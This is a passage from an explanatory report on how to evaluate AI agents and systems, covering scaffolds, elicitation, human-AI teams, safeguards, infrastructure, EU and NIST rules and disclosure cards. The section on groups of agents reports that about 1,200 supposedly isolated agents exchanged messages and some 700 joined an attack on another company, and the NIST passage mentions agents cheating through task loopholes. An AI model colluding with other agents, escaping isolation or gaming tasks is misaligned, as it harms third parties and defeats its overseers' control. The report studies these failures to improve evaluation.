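For a claim about models across many kinds of agent work, spreading tasks over several benchmarks is more efficient than running them all on one. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also ranked models by each one's lasting contribution, estimated from all nine benchmarks together. This ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside tests, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by simple average score. But each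 comparison included only 6 to 20 models, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### One locked scaffold or several

Evaluators can compare models with a *locked* design, in which every model runs in the same scaffold, or a *crossed* design, in which every model runs in each of several scaffolds. Most published comparisons use neither, because each developer reports results for its own model in a scaffold of its choice.

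Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* for a locked design that the whole field would share. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and success criteria, but a common scaffold would build prompts, manage memory and process tool calls. They compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold air speed and temperature constant so that any difference in results comes from the shape of the wing.

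Many of the differences that a common scaffold would remove have little to do with a model's ability. One scaffold rejects a tool request that contains a stray comma, while another repairs it. The standard instructions in one function-calling test are about 200 words long, while those in smolagents, a popular general scaffold, are about 2,000 words long and include worked examples. When a conversation grows too long, one scaffold deletes the oldest part and another summarises it, so the same model may lose an early clue in one and keep it in the other.

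Locking the scaffold, however, does not remove the effect of how well each model fits it. A model that does best in one scaffold may do worse in another, so testing in several is more informative. In the invented case, suppose an evaluator can run each model 200 times. Running 50 tasks in each of four scaffolds gives a model ranking with a reliability of 0.82, while running 200 tasks in one scaffold gives 0.55.

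The evaluator who used one scaffold also could not discover this, because those data cannot separate a good model from a good fit between model and scaffold. *M* and *MS* appear as one variance of 1.8, and the calculated reliability is 0.99. That figure is correct for the order of the models in that scaffold, but misleading if a reader takes it to describe the models in general.

Zhu and colleagues make a version of this argument themselves when they reject products such as Claude Code as the common scaffold. Developers optimise these products for their own models, so the test would measure how well another company's model works with software that wasn't designed for it. They recommend a neutral scaffold, such as smolagents. But a neutral scaffold may still suit some models better than others, because some developers may have trained their models on similar loops.

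Technical details can favour some models too. OpenAI's interface rejects one way of describing a tool's inputs, and Google's rejects some features that other interfaces accept. The designer of a common scaffold must either restrict every tool to what all the interfaces allow or write separate versions for different models. Zhu and colleagues accept that any such specification will need to change, so they propose numbering each version and comparing scores only within a version, as is done with some computer hardware benchmarks.

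A *minimal* common scaffold, such as a bare loop with a few tools, also leaves most decisions to the model, so a score is more likely to meet the ownership condition. Outsiders can inspect all of the scaffold, too. But even a minimal scaffold requires particular skills. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model has to write good notes because the harness keeps little else. In the repaired ComtradeBench, it has to copy out long lists. Models that are good at these tasks gain an advantage that may disappear in a product whose scaffold handles the tasks for them.

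A score may still depend partly on the scaffold when every model is treated alike. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 14 models in its own scaffold, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules, and reports a check that found no favour to any model family. Claude models came first on two of the main measures, average score and the share of tasks passed in all three trials. The scaffold's design drew partly on Claude Code, which may have helped them, but they might have come first anyway. Running the leading models in a second, unrelated scaffold would help show whether the design made a difference.

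The researchers did vary one other part of the setup, the model that played the user and judged the results in tasks with long conversations. This was a Claude model, which might have favoured Claude, so they repeated these tests for three of the evaluated models with Google and OpenAI models in that role. Claude Opus 4.6 came first each time, leading by 2.6 points with either the Claude or the OpenAI judge and by 5.3 with the Google judge. This is good evidence against that bias, and the same method would work for scaffolds.

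A full crossed design takes more work to set up, since somebody has to make every model work in every scaffold. An evaluator can skip some combinations if the rest overlap enough. If models A and B both run in one scaffold, and B and C both run in another, the evaluator can compare A with C through B. Hardy and colleagues relied on such links, including nine models that ran on every benchmark. But comparing A with C this way assumes that neither model suits its scaffold unusually well, and a design with many gaps gives little information about whether that is true.

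An evaluator must also choose which scaffolds to include. The result is an average over the chosen scaffolds, so adding a poor one that nobody would use makes it less relevant, even though *s* in the formula goes up. Variety also matters, because four versions of one loop with slightly different prompts would probably help and hinder the same models. The formula would count them as four, but they would provide little more information than one.

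### In this scaffold, on average, or at best

Suppose an evaluator runs two models in four scaffolds, on so many tasks that chance hardly affects the scores.

| Scaffold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% |
| 2 | 58% | 66% |
| 3 | 54% | 64% |
| 4 | 62% | 60% |
| Average | 61% | 63% |

A beats B by eight points in scaffold 1, but B beats A by two points on average over these scaffolds. For the best possible scaffold, the table gives only lower bounds of 70% for A and 66% for B, since either model might score higher in a fifth scaffold.

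A claim about a model's best performance depends on *elicitation*, the work of choosing the prompts, tools and scaffold that bring out that performance. The model's best possible rate is its highest true success rate in any scaffold. Evaluators can try only some scaffolds, so each result is a lower bound on that rate, and running more trials cannot make it an upper bound.

An evaluator who tested Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard only in CORE-Agent would have reported an accurate count of 42%, but the model scored far higher in Claude Code. In a simpler case, a line in the instructions explaining that the pages start at 1 would probably have prevented most of GPT-4o's failures with duplicate records. An evaluator should include that line when testing whether the model can remove duplicates, but leave it out when testing how the model copes with an unfamiliar service.

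Settings count as elicitation too. Ye and colleagues gave each model the highest available reasoning budget, which limits how much text it can produce before answering. Moving from the low to the high budget raised the share of general tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in all three trials by 23.6 points, but raised GPT-5.4's share by at most 3.7 points. Giving every model the low budget would have treated them just as equally, but Gemini would have looked much worse beside GPT-5.4. Two models' best scores are even harder to compare if an evaluator spends a month improving the scaffold for one and an afternoon on the other.

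The best observed score is a lower bound only if the successes are real and due to the model. Chance can inflate this score. If a model's true success rate is 60% in each of six scaffolds, with 50 independent runs per scaffold, the highest of the six scores will average about 69%. The evaluator can correct for this by rerunning the highest-scoring scaffold on new tasks. A faulty scorer can also inflate the score, as it did for invented trade records.

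A less obvious error is to credit the model with work the scaffold did. The two leading models scored 97.5 on the original ComtradeBench, but that is not a lower bound on their ability to collect data, because a script without any model scored 96.8. The ownership condition therefore applies to elicitation too. Explaining how the pages are numbered helps the model do the task, whereas code that fetches and cleans the records does the task for it. Many forms of help, such as a checker or a ready-made plan, fall between these two, and whether a score achieved with them can be credited to the model depends on which decisions the claim is about.

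Failed attempts are only indirect evidence that a model *cannot* do something. The evidence is stronger if skilled people tried several quite different scaffolds and their later improvements added little, though a better approach may still exist. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, so a score that has stopped rising in one kind of scaffold is weak evidence of a limit in the model.

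## Are users, safeguards and infrastructure part of the system?

Evaluators who want a model's best score write the prompts themselves, but on the benefits office's website claimants write them, and some leave out their wage or misread the answer. The office therefore has to decide whether its reliability figure covers the claimants. It also has to decide whether to include the safeguards around the model, the machines and online services the assistant depends on, and any other agents working at the same time. Including any of these changes what the figure is evidence for, and may change the figure itself.

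### People using the system

A model's score on its own can be a poor guide to how well people do with its help. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used test. For their main experiment, they recruited 650 people online to answer three questions each alone and nine with a chatbot. Participants earned ten cents per right answer and could use the chatbot however they liked. It ran on either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models. The researchers also put every question directly to each model 50 times.

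The models' accuracy differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 points when the models had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, and by 10 points when the models could reply freely. On mathematics, GPT-4o did better alone than people did with its help, but Llama did not. Judging from the conversations, people sometimes lowered accuracy by leaving out details that the direct test had supplied, and sometimes raised it by catching errors in the model's reasoning. Llama made more of these errors.

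Adding people also shrank the difference between the models. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when each answered alone in free text. The lead fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. An office that paid for the better model because of the 25-point lead would probably be disappointed.

The office can't replace a user study by combining the model's score with the score of unaided people. Chang and colleagues tried this for each question, and their predictions correlated at only 0.55 to 0.63 with the accuracy of people using the chatbot. A simulated user may partly replace a study. Training one on some of the conversations raised its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions by more than 0.2. The office could use such a simulator to discard weak versions of its assistant and test the best one with claimants.

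A clinical trial of a model from the same generation found an even larger gap between the model alone and the people using it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know each physician's group marked both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with an estimated difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

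The model in that last result did not work entirely alone. Clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the findings, and the researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts. The 92% therefore describes a model given a good summary and a good prompt, which the physicians did not have. It is not the success rate of a model that interviews patients.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover many more tasks, combining 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse (interval 0.18 to 0.52) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only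 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong.

Comparing the combination with whichever of the person and the AI scored higher is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher score may partly reflect luck. If the person, the AI and the combination were equally good and each average came from 30 trials, the combination would appear to be about 0.1 standard deviations worse. That probably explains only part of the 0.35. Results differed greatly between experiments, so the average is a weak guide to any one office. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although other features of those experiments could be responsible.

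Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons tested the AI alone. Without that test, a study can show that the assistant helps staff, but not whether staff using the assistant do better than the assistant alone.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat a person and an AI system working under a fixed protocol as one process with its own reliability. The protocol specifies how the person consults the system and combines its output with their own judgement. In the office, staff who write down an answer before seeing the assistant's follow a different protocol from staff who see the assistant's first, and each protocol needs its own test. If *L* is the rate of error, the pair achieves *complementarity* when

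*L*(pair) < the smaller of *L*(person) and *L*(AI)

Passing this test isn't enough to justify using the pair. Two poor performers can pass it by doing slightly better together but still poorly, and results can improve on average while getting worse for one group of claimants. The improvement may also take more staff time than it is worth.

A reliability figure that includes people is specific to those people, their training and their interface. It doesn't show which person or component was responsible for the result. Jarmak points out that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed to judge the work. An office whose staff approve wrong answers might retrain them when it should instead display the relevant handbook passage beside each draft.

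### Safeguards on and off

In another fictional test, the office makes 100,000 runs and finds another claimant's personal details in 200 answers. It adds a filter to block them, repeats the test, and finds four leaks. The filter also blocks 1,000 harmless answers, which lowers the share of correct answers from 91% to about 90%.

The rate of 200 in 100,000 applies if the filter breaks or a second office installs the assistant without it. The rate of 4 in 100,000 describes what reaches claimants in ordinary use. It would be too low for someone deliberately trying to obtain another person's details, since that person could keep rewording requests until one got past the filter. To estimate that risk, the office would have to test the service with the filter in place against people trying to defeat it.

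AI developers need figures measured without safeguards for a similar reason. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the framework that Google DeepMind had published for its most capable models, which sets *critical capability levels* at which a model may pose heightened risk without further protection. Testing only the public product could miss that a model has reached such a level, because a good filter would hide the capability. A low rate of harmful answers from the product is evidence that the protection works on the tested requests, not that the model lacks the capability.

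"Safeguards off" also needs a definition. Developers train models to refuse some requests and also place filters around them, so a model may still refuse after an evaluator switches off the filters. Refusals can affect ordinary scores too, because a score on tasks that models sometimes refuse combines how well a model works with how often it refuses. According to the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a command line, most of the errors that remain in version 4.0 are refusals or outputs that exceed the length limit. They removed two tasks because models refused them.

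For very severe harms, even one incident is unacceptable, and a test that finds none may still be too short. McDermid and colleagues suggest counting each activation of a safeguard as an incident. Activations are more common than harm, so evaluators can measure their rate, and harm would occur only if several safeguards also failed. But evaluators can infer a low rate of harm only if the safeguards don't fail together, as two filters built on the same language model might. A lack of activations can also mean that a filter is broken, so whoever runs the system should regularly send the filter answers that it ought to block.

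### Memory, time and crashes

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and time, so tighter limits on them can change its test score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of faults in the computing environment. Anthropic's setup stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's provider let tasks exceed it briefly.

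Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness under six sets of limits. These are the results for three of them.

| Resources allowed | Runs with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No detectable difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

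Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether reduced crashes by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The drop in crashes accounts for only part of that rise. The extra memory also allowed the agent to succeed with methods that had been impossible before.

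One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large software packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out before writing any of the solution. Others write the calculation from scratch and need far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours methods that need little memory, while a generous one favours agents that make good use of large tools. A company that runs agents on small machines should test them under tight limits, even if the leaderboard uses generous ones.

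The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten runs of each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It advises readers to doubt any lead of less than three points until they know the agents ran with matching resources.

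Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources in version 4.0, which gives agents eight hours per task. Even this limit affects some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time, and it used 21.6 billion tokens across the whole test, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The maintainers also introduced version numbers that show whether old results need updating. Evaluators have to run the agents again if the tasks or the agents' resources change, but only have to rescore the old runs if the scorer changes. Changes to the documentation require neither.

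Whether a crash counts as a failure depends on the claim being made. An evaluator comparing how well models write code can repeat a crashed run if the machine caused the crash, but not if a program the agent chose to run caused it. If the claim is about the service, every crash has to count, because the user got no answer.

### Services and models that change

The assistant also depends on services that the office doesn't control. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model service responds more slowly when busy, but it did not measure the effect. Web pages also change, so a search agent may find a different answer in October than in June. A fixed collection of documents, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, allows a fair comparison between agents but cannot show how they handle pages that have moved or gone out of date.

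A supplier may replace a model while keeping its name. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. Copies of one system can also diverge. If two hospitals each update their copy with local data, the same findings may lead to different diagnoses on the same day. Anyone reporting a reliability figure for "the system" would then have to specify which hospital's copy it applies to, and at what time.

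An update can improve the model and still make its users less accurate. People learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can invalidate what they have learned. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a system until they adjusted. A test of the new model alone would miss this drop, and a test with new users might miss it too, since they have no experience with the old version.

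The office can look for silent changes by regularly running a saved set of questions against a saved copy of the handbook. If the score falls, the cause is probably the supplier's model or another outside service. If it holds steady while more claimants get wrong answers, the cause is more likely to be the current handbook, the website or the questions people are asking. The saved set has to be fairly large, because with 100 questions the office would probably miss a fall from 91% to 88%. With 1,000, it would have a better than even chance of noticing.

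### Groups of agents

Figures for single runs can also miss what many agents do together. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files during a security evaluation, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on another company.

Testing one agent at a time cannot measure behaviour that depends on messages from other agents. The evaluator has to treat the whole group as the system, including any storage or message channel through which one agent's output can reach another. The class of occasions also changes, because a group of 1,200 agents that works together once provides only one occasion for group behaviour, however many runs are in the log. If ten such trials produced no incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the incident rate would still be 26%.

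### Is safety a property of the whole system?

Engineers were arguing for wide boundaries long before language models. In an MIT Press interview carried by MIT News, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson traced the field of system safety to American missile programmes of the 1950s. *System safety engineering* (2014) summarises her argument that accidents rarely come from one failed component, and usually come from several events together and from unintended interactions. She concludes that safety is "a system property, not a component property".

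Leveson also holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, in a passage that *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes. If the benefits assistant applies an abolished rule correctly every time, it is highly reliable when judged by the old handbook but harms everyone who follows its advice. If it leaves half of all questions unanswered and sends those claimants to staff, it is unreliable as a source of answers but may harm nobody.

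The surroundings can also determine which failures are dangerous. McDermid and colleagues compare a humanoid robot in a care home with the same robot in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people, so it must limit the force it uses. In the factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomous functions before they approach. Some engineering standards allow engineers to analyse a part without reference to a particular use, but McDermid and colleagues found in practice that this was harder than analysing one actual design. An electric motor for cars, for example, might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and an analysis without a particular car in mind has to cover every arrangement.

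Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply a similar argument to the misuse of language models. A fraudulent email may contain only an ordinary request to open a link, and the harm is on the linked page, which the model never receives. Training the model to refuse to write such emails would make it refuse ordinary ones too. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming mail.

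They limit this claim in several ways. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, so it makes sense to train models to refuse them. They think the argument applies less strongly to many failures other than misuse, and they accept that studying the model itself makes sense when, for instance, people rely too heavily on it for legal or medical advice. They also want experts to keep testing what attackers could do with the newest models, to warn the people who build defences early.

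Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. That argument is about where to apply safety measures, but there is also a strong practical reason to measure reliability at the level of the model. One model can end up in thousands of products, and most of their builders lack the resources for a long test. If a model makes a serious error once in 10,000 runs, a builder who makes 1,000 test runs has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a developer who makes 30,000 runs has a 95% chance. Without the developer's test, the fault could reach every product while nearly every builder reported a clean result.

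The developer's figure can't establish that any particular product is safe, so that part of Leveson's argument still holds. But builders can use the figure to decide which failures to look for in their own setting. McDermid and colleagues propose linking the two levels in this way. For example, people analyzing the safety of a ship that uses a model to plan voyages would draw on what the developers know about the model's limits. McDermid and colleagues present this as a direction for research and don't report a case in which anyone has done it.

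### Relevant to one deployment, portable to others

Each local condition the office includes makes its figure a better forecast for its own claimants but usually a worse one for other offices' claimants. The website's 84%, from its first 1,000 claimants, depends on the assistant, this office's outages and the way its claimants type. It is the right figure for deciding how many staff the office needs to correct mistakes. A second office with a better website would learn more from the 91% on the test questions, and the 84% will go out of date if the first office repairs its website.

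The office can make the wide figure more useful to other offices by recording why runs failed. Perhaps 20 of the 1,000 claimants hit an outage, 50 mistyped their earnings and 10 asked about a rule that had just changed. Of the other 920, 840 got the right answer, which is 91.3%. Another office with the same rules has a form that catches most typing errors, so it expects only 10 claimants in 1,000 to mistype their earnings. If its outages and rule changes are as frequent as the first office's, it can expect about 877 right answers, which is 91.3% of the 960 claimants unaffected by these problems.

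This estimate assumes that people who mistype their earnings ask questions of ordinary difficulty. They may have the most complicated wages, in which case the form would help less than estimated. The second office would still need a trial with its own claimants, but it would know what result to expect and where to look for the cause if the result was much lower.

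## Which unit does each decision need, and what should a report state?

The second office could run a trial with its own claimants to decide whether to put the assistant on its website. A developer could not use that trial to decide whether to replace the retriever, nor could a government use it to judge whether a new model is dangerous. Each of these decisions needs a different unit and is prone to a different mistake.

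| Decision | Unit | Evidence needed | Wrong inference to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a fault | Component, on inputs saved from real runs | Failed runs repeated with one part changed, and a control | "The part scores higher, so users get more right answers" |
| Choosing a model for one's own scaffold | Pipeline, per task, with each model in that scaffold | The same tasks and limits for every model, several runs each | "The winner here is the better model everywhere" |
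| Buying a product | Pipeline as sold, in a named version, per task | The buyer's own tasks, with scoring the supplier doesn't control | "The supplier's score will hold for our users" |
| Judging whether a model crosses a danger threshold | Model at its best, with safeguards off | Serious attempts in several different scaffolds | "It failed our test, so it can't do this" |
| Approving a deployment | Whole system, per session or per year of use | A trial with real users, long enough for the harm in question | "We saw no failures, so there will be none" |
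| Tracking progress in the field | Model in fixed scaffolds, per task | Old and new models under the same conditions | "The best published score rose, so models improved by that much" |

El Filali and Bedar blame some of the confusion about benchmarks on people who treat different purposes as interchangeable. A builder who has just changed a system wants to know whether the change broke it. A sudden 20-point drop in the score is a warning, whatever the score was before. A buyer needs to know how high the score is. The benefits office can therefore keep using its 1,000 tidy test questions to check each update, even though they poorly predict what claimants will experience.

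The danger and progress rows both concern models, but they treat the scaffold in opposite ways. Someone tracking progress keeps the scaffold fixed so that gains from new software aren't mistaken for a better model, whereas someone testing for danger looks for the scaffold that gets the most out of each model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in its guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It says evaluators should always score outputs the same way for every model, but how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one.

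A fixed scaffold goes out of date. When evaluators replace it, they can run a few old models on both the old and new scaffolds to see how much of the next rise in scores comes from the new scaffold. In a danger test, a score just under the threshold gives little assurance that the model will stay below it, because somebody may find a better scaffold after the model's release.

### Models and systems in European law

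The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can be built into many downstream systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The benefits assistant would be an AI system, and the model inside it would probably be a general-purpose one.

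*Article 55* of the EU AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk from very capable models that could affect the whole EU market. These companies must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

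The unit for this evaluation is the model, but Article 55 doesn't specify a scaffold. If one company tested its model in a bare loop and another used an elaborate harness, their results would mean quite different things. El Filali and Bedar argue that the Act made evaluation a legal duty without settling what it involves, which leaves companies to define it. Article 55 also requires companies to assess risks that stem from the model's use and to report serious incidents. Many of these risks and incidents will arise in deployed systems, so a score for the model covers only part of what Article 55 requires.

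Companies can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Those that don't follow the code must show the Commission that they have another adequate method. The International Network notes that the code's Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. A company would find that hard to demonstrate if it tested a model in a bare loop while its customers ran the model in a much better scaffold. Reproducibility is just as hard to demonstrate without a record of the scaffold, because another evaluator would have to rebuild it. The code therefore seems to make the scaffold part of the evidence, even though the legal duty concerns the model.

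The Act's other set of duties covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. Article 15 deals with their accuracy and robustness. According to *Recital 74*, these systems should perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, at a level of accuracy appropriate to their intended purpose. The instructions for use should declare the expected level of performance.

The unit here is a system in a stated use, over its whole life, so neither a score for the model inside it nor a single test before launch would be enough. But if an AI system is "machine-based", it seems to exclude the people who use it. The supplier of the benefits assistant might then declare the 91% scored on the test questions, although only 84% of claimants left with the right answer. The reference to intended purpose gives some protection, because a supplier selling the assistant for public use would struggle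 to justify testing it only on tidy questions written by staff.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, which worried companies because standards and technical guidance were lacking (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*). Six days before that deadline, an amending regulation came into force (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and on 2 August 2028 for AI that also comes under product-safety law (Cuatrecasas). Developers already have to evaluate models with systemic risk, but the Act's requirement to declare the accuracy of a high-risk system built on one won't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

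### Guidance from NIST and the International Network

American guidance is voluntary. NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its practices for automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* includes agent systems in its scope, although the draft's title mentions only language models. The guidance divides the work into defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Because it covers both models and agents, it doesn't prescribe one unit, so evaluators have to choose one when they define their objective.

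The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on the NIST draft but excludes agent evaluations because agents raise extra problems, including scaffold design and agent reliability. It refers readers to the NIST draft and to Rabanser and colleagues' paper for those problems. An evaluator of the benefits assistant can still use much of its advice. Evaluators who refine prompts between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. That record would show whether one model received more tuning than another.

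The Network also advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, and to make sure that tests of typical performance reflect how the model would perform in practice. An evaluator estimating how well the assistant will serve claimants shouldn't quote the score from the best of 20 prompts if the office will use a different prompt.

To estimate the uncertainty around a score, NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models in AI 800-3. These are regressions that can estimate both how hard each question is and how well each AI model performs. NIST tested them on 22 AI models and three question-and-answer benchmarks, and found that they could estimate accuracy on the wider population of questions and measure the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. For agents, the regression would also need terms for the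 scaffold and for how well each AI model suits it, like those in Hardy and colleagues' analysis.

NIST also advises evaluators on agents that cheat, for instance by exploiting a loophole in a task. It recommends reviewing transcripts, closing the loopholes and standardising what agents may do. What agents may do also affects the boundary of the unit. If one agent may search the web during a test and another may not, their scores are for different pipelines, and the first agent might find the answers online.

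### Proposals for disclosure

Official guidance leaves much unspecified about how to describe a scaffold. The most detailed proposal is the Harness Card, a set of seven headings that Zhang, Xu and colleagues published in May 2026 along with their argument that harnesses often matter more than models.

| Heading | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Network access, time limits, maximum number of steps |
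| Tools | List of tools, format of error messages |
| Context | Size limit, how the harness shortens old material, stored memory |
| Scheduling | Rules for retrying, stopping and returning to an earlier state |
| Observability | Logs that allow an audit after the run |
| Verification | Checks on the model's output, including self-checks |
| Governance | Permissions and points where a person must approve |

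The group's own experiment shows why the details help. The full harness limited the context to about 32,000 tokens and summarised older steps, while the minimal one allowed about 200,000 and kept everything. All three models scored higher with the full harness, although a reader who knew only the size limits might expect the opposite. The harnesses differed in many other ways, so researchers can't tell from the card which difference mattered, but they can use it to decide what to vary next.

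Zhang, Xu and colleagues also want evaluators to run at least two models in each of two harnesses, keeping the tasks, time limits and scorer the same. Besides the variances HV and MV, they recommend reporting how often the order of two models reverses, and partial eta-squared:

*η*²ₚ = *SS*_interaction / (*SS*_interaction + *SS*_error)

The *SS* terms are sums of squares, which measure variation. The first measures how much the effect of changing the harness differs between models, and the second measures unexplained variation between runs. The overall measure can be high even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose model A scores 70% in one harness and 90% in another, while model B scores 40% and 80%. B gains twice as much as A, but A leads in both. The group warns about this and adds that the measure tends to be too high in small grids. A grid of two models and two harnesses allows only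 one reversal, so it is a weak basis for a claim about other harnesses.

Even if developers describe their harness accurately, they can still choose the one that makes their model look best. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this as an open problem. The shared harness proposed by Zhu and colleagues would address this by removing that choice when the aim is to compare models, while still letting commercial products use different harnesses. Benchmark designers would also have to supply an environment that resets to the same state before every run.

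Zhu and colleagues respond to the objection that a shared-harness test is artificial by comparing it to a written exam. They argue that an exam can't reproduce a job, but a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench Hard count against this argument, because the model did far better in a second scaffold. A low score in the shared harness could therefore discourage a buyer from choosing a model that would work well in the buyer's own harness.

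They also oppose combining everything into one number. In their scheme, one model counts as strictly better than another only if it does better on all four of correctness, number of steps, tokens and speed. That avoids arbitrary weights, but many pairs of models could not be ranked, since the more accurate model often uses more tokens. A buyer would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against the other measures.

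Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, who audited ComtradeBench, propose a *validity card* that states the strongest claim a benchmark's scores can support. An auditor marks each item as pass, fail or not probed, and "not probed" does not count as a pass. The two most important items are whether the scorer can distinguish correct work from bad work and whether the model makes the decisions that the test is meant to measure. Scores support a claim about a model's capability only if both items pass and the auditor can replay the run.

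The group tested the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard scorer that compares tool calls with a specification. For each of 400 tasks, they submitted one correct call and four bad ones, and the scorer judged all 2,000 correctly. Their card still permits only the claim that a model's calls comply with the specification, because the scorer never checks whether a call works. For τ-bench, which has a sound scorer but no rule about scaffolds, the card permits a claim about the model and scaffold together.

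This kind of card is easier for a buyer to use than a list of settings, but its pass/fail grades are crude. A scorer that is wrong once in 1,000 runs and one that is wrong once in 20 might both pass. The group has also tried the card on only three benchmarks, one of them its own.

The Harness Card describes the boundary of a pipeline but has no field for the number of runs or the choice of tasks. The shared harness makes scores comparable, and the validity card limits what people may claim from them. None of these proposals includes an expiry date for scores.

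Current practice falls short of all three, according to the people who propose them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues write that published scores rarely come with a description of the harness, and Zhu and colleagues write that no benchmark reports its surrounding software in detail. Both papers argue for reform, and their sweeping claims have exceptions. METR names the scaffolds it uses, and ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses side by side. Readers of a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, can check whether each agent score comes with the scaffold's name and version, its tools and limits, and the number of runs. A score without these details may be accurate, but nobody outside the company can reproduce it or compare it fairly with a rival's.

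### A sample report

The benefits office could report its results in one table. The counts come from its earlier tests, and the other details are also fictional.

| | Component: retriever | Pipeline: assistant | Whole system: public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | First search only | From question to answer or referral | Assistant, website, network and claimant |
| Version | Search index of 1 May 2026 | Assistant 3.0, with model version, prompts and settings on file | Assistant 3.0 on the public website, June 2026 |
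| Occasions | 1,000 questions written by staff | The same 1,000 questions | First 1,000 claimants |
| Runs | One search per question | One run per question | One session per claimant |
| Success | Governing passage is among the four results | Right sum under the handbook | Claimant leaves with the right sum under the law |
| Result | 950 (95.0%) | 910 right (91.0%), 40 referred, 50 wrong | 840 right (84.0%) |
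| 95% interval | 93.5% to 96.2% | 89.1% to 92.6% | 81.6% to 86.1% |
| Scorer | Staff chose the governing passages before the test | Program compares sums; staff checked 100 verdicts and disagreed with one | Staff recalculated each payment from payslips |
| Exclusions | None | 12 runs repeated after the test machine crashed | None; outages count as failures |
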